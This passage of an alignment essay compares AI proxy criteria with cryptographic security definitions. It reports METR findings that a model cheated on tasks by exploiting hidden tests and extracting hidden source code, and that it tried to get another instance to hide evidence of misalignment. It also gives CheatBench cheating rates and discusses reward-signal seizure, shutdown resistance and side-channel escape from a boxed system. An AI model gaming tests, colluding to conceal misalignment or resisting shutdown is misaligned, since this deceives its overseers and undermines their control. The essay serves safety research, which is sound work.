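A search for the highest score on the criterion picks B, which is 1 point worse for people than A. An adversary would pick C, which is 109 points worse than A. The criterion overrates C by 105 points, but this does no harm because the search never picks C. In general, the loss from a search is at most the amount by which the criterion overrates the chosen option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. A definition that holds against an adversary must also cover C, so it is stricter than the search requires.

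This difference disappears if there is an option D with a score of 1,000 and a true value of −100. The search then does as much harm as the enemy, without any hostility. Arbital describes such an option for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so we can infer little from this about when a real system would find such an option. But it shows that the highest-scoring option can be terrible even when nothing has malfunctioned.

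### Cheating on software tasks

A measurement from June 2026 gives some idea of how far current AI systems exploit such gaps. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The result was about 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were discarded. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A few months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

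METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained an exploit that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

These results support the claim that a hard search finds gaps. The criterion was passing the tests, the intention was for the model to do the work, and the difference between the two changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. But the results don't show that the model behaved as an adversary would. A student who steals an answer key wants a good grade and may have nothing against the teacher. METR was testing the model's capabilities, not its alignment, and believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

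METR also mentions behavior that comes closer to thinking back. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such behavior was fairly open, because this suggests that people would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less often, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. According to METR, the review didn't change any conclusions.)

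Models also differ in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The probability of cheating was 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's developers, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. This fits Pope's view that developers can reduce the exploitation of specifications.

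An 11 percent rate of cheating is much less reassuring by the standards of a security definition. If each task carried an independent 11 percent chance of cheating, a model would have about a 90 percent chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks. Whether this matters depends on what one successful exploit could do. On a software test, it spoils a measurement. If the criterion controlled something that people couldn't undo, even a 1 percent rate might be too high.

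### Systems that help their developers

Even if hard search finds gaps, a criterion might be safe without a definition that holds against every adversary. Wentworth concedes that people were right to trust the one-time pad before anyone could prove it secure, so his argument for definitions mainly concerns what developers can know before they rely on a system.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that alignment needed the equivalent of exactly zero leakage, because nobody plans to contain a hostile AI. The commenter argued that the plan is to create systems that are on people's side and use their optimization to keep everything on course, so there may never be an opponent who exploits every tiny flaw. TLW, who had raised the problem of exact zeros, replied that the leaking radio was then a poor example, since its eavesdropper is that kind of opponent. The commenter accepted this and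 admitted that Wentworth hadn't argued that people could achieve alignment by guessing true names.

A system that helps to correct its own flaws could make exact definitions unnecessary, but only if it is close enough to what people want that its corrections are improvements. If each round of corrections halves the remaining error, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth, but if each round increases the error by 50 percent, ten rounds multiply it by about 58. Developers would need to know which case they were in before relying on the system's help, and a system that pursued the wrong goal might report improvement in both.

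Another commenter rejected the choice between being lucky and finding true names, arguing that the outcome depends on how strongly AI systems come to resist correction as they grow more capable, which is unknown. If they don't resist, alignment happens by default. If their resistance is unlimited, only a true name will work. In between, ordinary methods may be enough if oversight is strong enough for the system. This seems a better way to state the disagreement than saying that only adversary-proof definitions are safe, which in effect assumes extreme resistance.

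Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* is a design rule that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready for the internet, they should design it not to try to go online, and still keep it disconnected. Similarly, a nuclear power plant has a containment shell in case the core melts down, but the shell is not a reason to plan on a meltdown.

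The rule forbids running any computation that searches for ways to hurt people, even if designers expect it to find nothing. To rule out an escape, for example, they would have to anticipate every strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. They would also be wasting computing power on a search they want to fail. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to comply. Designers can align the AI well enough in a domain that they don't mind if its searches there succeed, or they can keep it from searching there at all, with measures to make a harmful search fail only as a fallback.

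Turner uses the same principle against designs in which one part of a system tries to get high marks and another part tries not to be fooled. The principle also counts against schemes that set several AI systems against each other, such as debate. Arbital's article on the safety mindset adds that superintelligent systems could probably cooperate even where simpler agents would betray one another. The guarantees for debate do not cover this case.

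Nobody knows how to implement the rule in general. A shutdown button shows why, because an AI that has been switched off can't finish its task, and this gives it a reason to resist whatever the task is. Arbital lists several repairs and what goes wrong with each:

| Repair | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Make the AI want the button to exist | It wants nobody to press the button |
| Make it want the button pressed whenever people want that | It tries to stop people from wanting that |
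| Make it want to shut down once someone presses the button | It builds another agent to finish the task |
| Keep it from thinking about the button | This may be impossible, because an accurate model of the world includes the button |

A general search for ways to complete a task will by default include a search for ways to avoid shutdown. To follow the principle, designers would have to separate the harmful parts of a search from the useful ones, which requires a workable account of harm. They would therefore have to recognize a hostile search in advance instead of defeating it later. This could be easier, because they would only have to understand a system they built themselves, but they would still benefit from true names for "goal" and "optimizer".

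### A developer's position compared with a cryptographer's

If training does produce an adversary, developers will lack much of what cryptographers rely on. A security game specifies the adversary's goal, but an AI system's goal is whatever training produced, and might be exactly what the developers wanted. Developers could assume the worst and require the system to be safe whatever its goal is, but a system with certain goals would use any available action to cause harm, so only a system that couldn't affect anything would pass. Cryptographers can assume the worst about an eavesdropper because they don't need the eavesdropper to do any work for them. Developers also have no agreed definition of what counts as a win for the system, so they couldn't always tell whether it had won.

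An AI system also has a much wider interface than the adversary in the encryption game. It may act on anything in the world, including the people who judge it, whereas the adversary has no way to make the challenger misread the coin. Arbital describes human brains as complicated, poorly understood systems with no security guarantees. Turner imagines a panel of people with enhanced minds who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. He argues that some possible plan would impair the whole panel and make it write down a huge number.

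Developers could narrow the interface. The most secure design Arbital considers is a machine that checks whether mathematical statements have proofs and can send only 20 bits, at fixed times. Its output has about a million possible values, which leaves little room for persuasion but also limits what people can use it for. Even then, the processor might send signals by other routes. Researchers have made a computer transmit on cellphone frequencies just by controlling how it accessed its memory.

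Developers also have no real equivalent of a cipher's secret key. The closest thing is information they withhold from the system, such as the contents of a test or whether a situation is a test. These secrets are much less reliable than a random key. In METR's tasks, the hidden tests and source code were secrets of this kind, and Sol accessed some of them. METR also observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment.

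Unlike cryptographers, developers have the advantage of access to the possible adversary's own workings. They can choose its training data, inspect its internal calculations and run it again under different conditions. The advantage depends partly on how developers use this access. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's written reasoning, and METR approved of the company's decision not to train the model on how that reasoning looked, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The advantage also depends on whether developers understand what they see, and the results on backdoors suggest that having a program's complete description may not be enough.

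Assuming that the adversary has limited computing power helps developers less than it helps cryptographers. Even a superintelligence couldn't try 2¹²⁸ keys, so a good cipher might protect a file from it. But that protection comes from a reduction, or at least from long experience with a hard problem. Nobody has shown that an AI would have to solve a hard problem to mislead a rater or find an overlooked flaw in a test. Some of these tasks may be easy for a system only slightly more capable than the people who supervise it.

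Arbital therefore proposes a test in which designers ask whether their AI would hurt people if it were omniscient and omnipotent. If it would, they have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to do any damage. Shannon proved that the one-time pad withstands unlimited computation, but an AI's developers can't run Arbital's test or derive its result from anything they can currently measure.

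Cryptographers also have decades of failed attacks to learn from. Arbital quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who trusts a cipher only after it has survived years of analysis by the best experts. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought not even a government could break. Years afterward, he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

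Public attacks on a cipher provide good evidence about its security because the cipher stays the same and anyone who claims to have broken it can prove it by decrypting a new message. AI developers replace their models every few months, and an alignment method that worked on one model may fail on a more capable successor. People can test current methods only against current systems and human attackers, but the danger is supposed to come from systems that can do things neither can. A system that had learned to hide its failures would also make an unsafe method appear to pass its tests.

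Arbital still recommends as much outside criticism as possible, and prefers proposals formal enough that critics can settle what they imply. When Hay described how AIXI would seize its reward signal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else, because the mathematics determined what the agent would do. Most alignment proposals are too informal for critics to show a failure this clearly.
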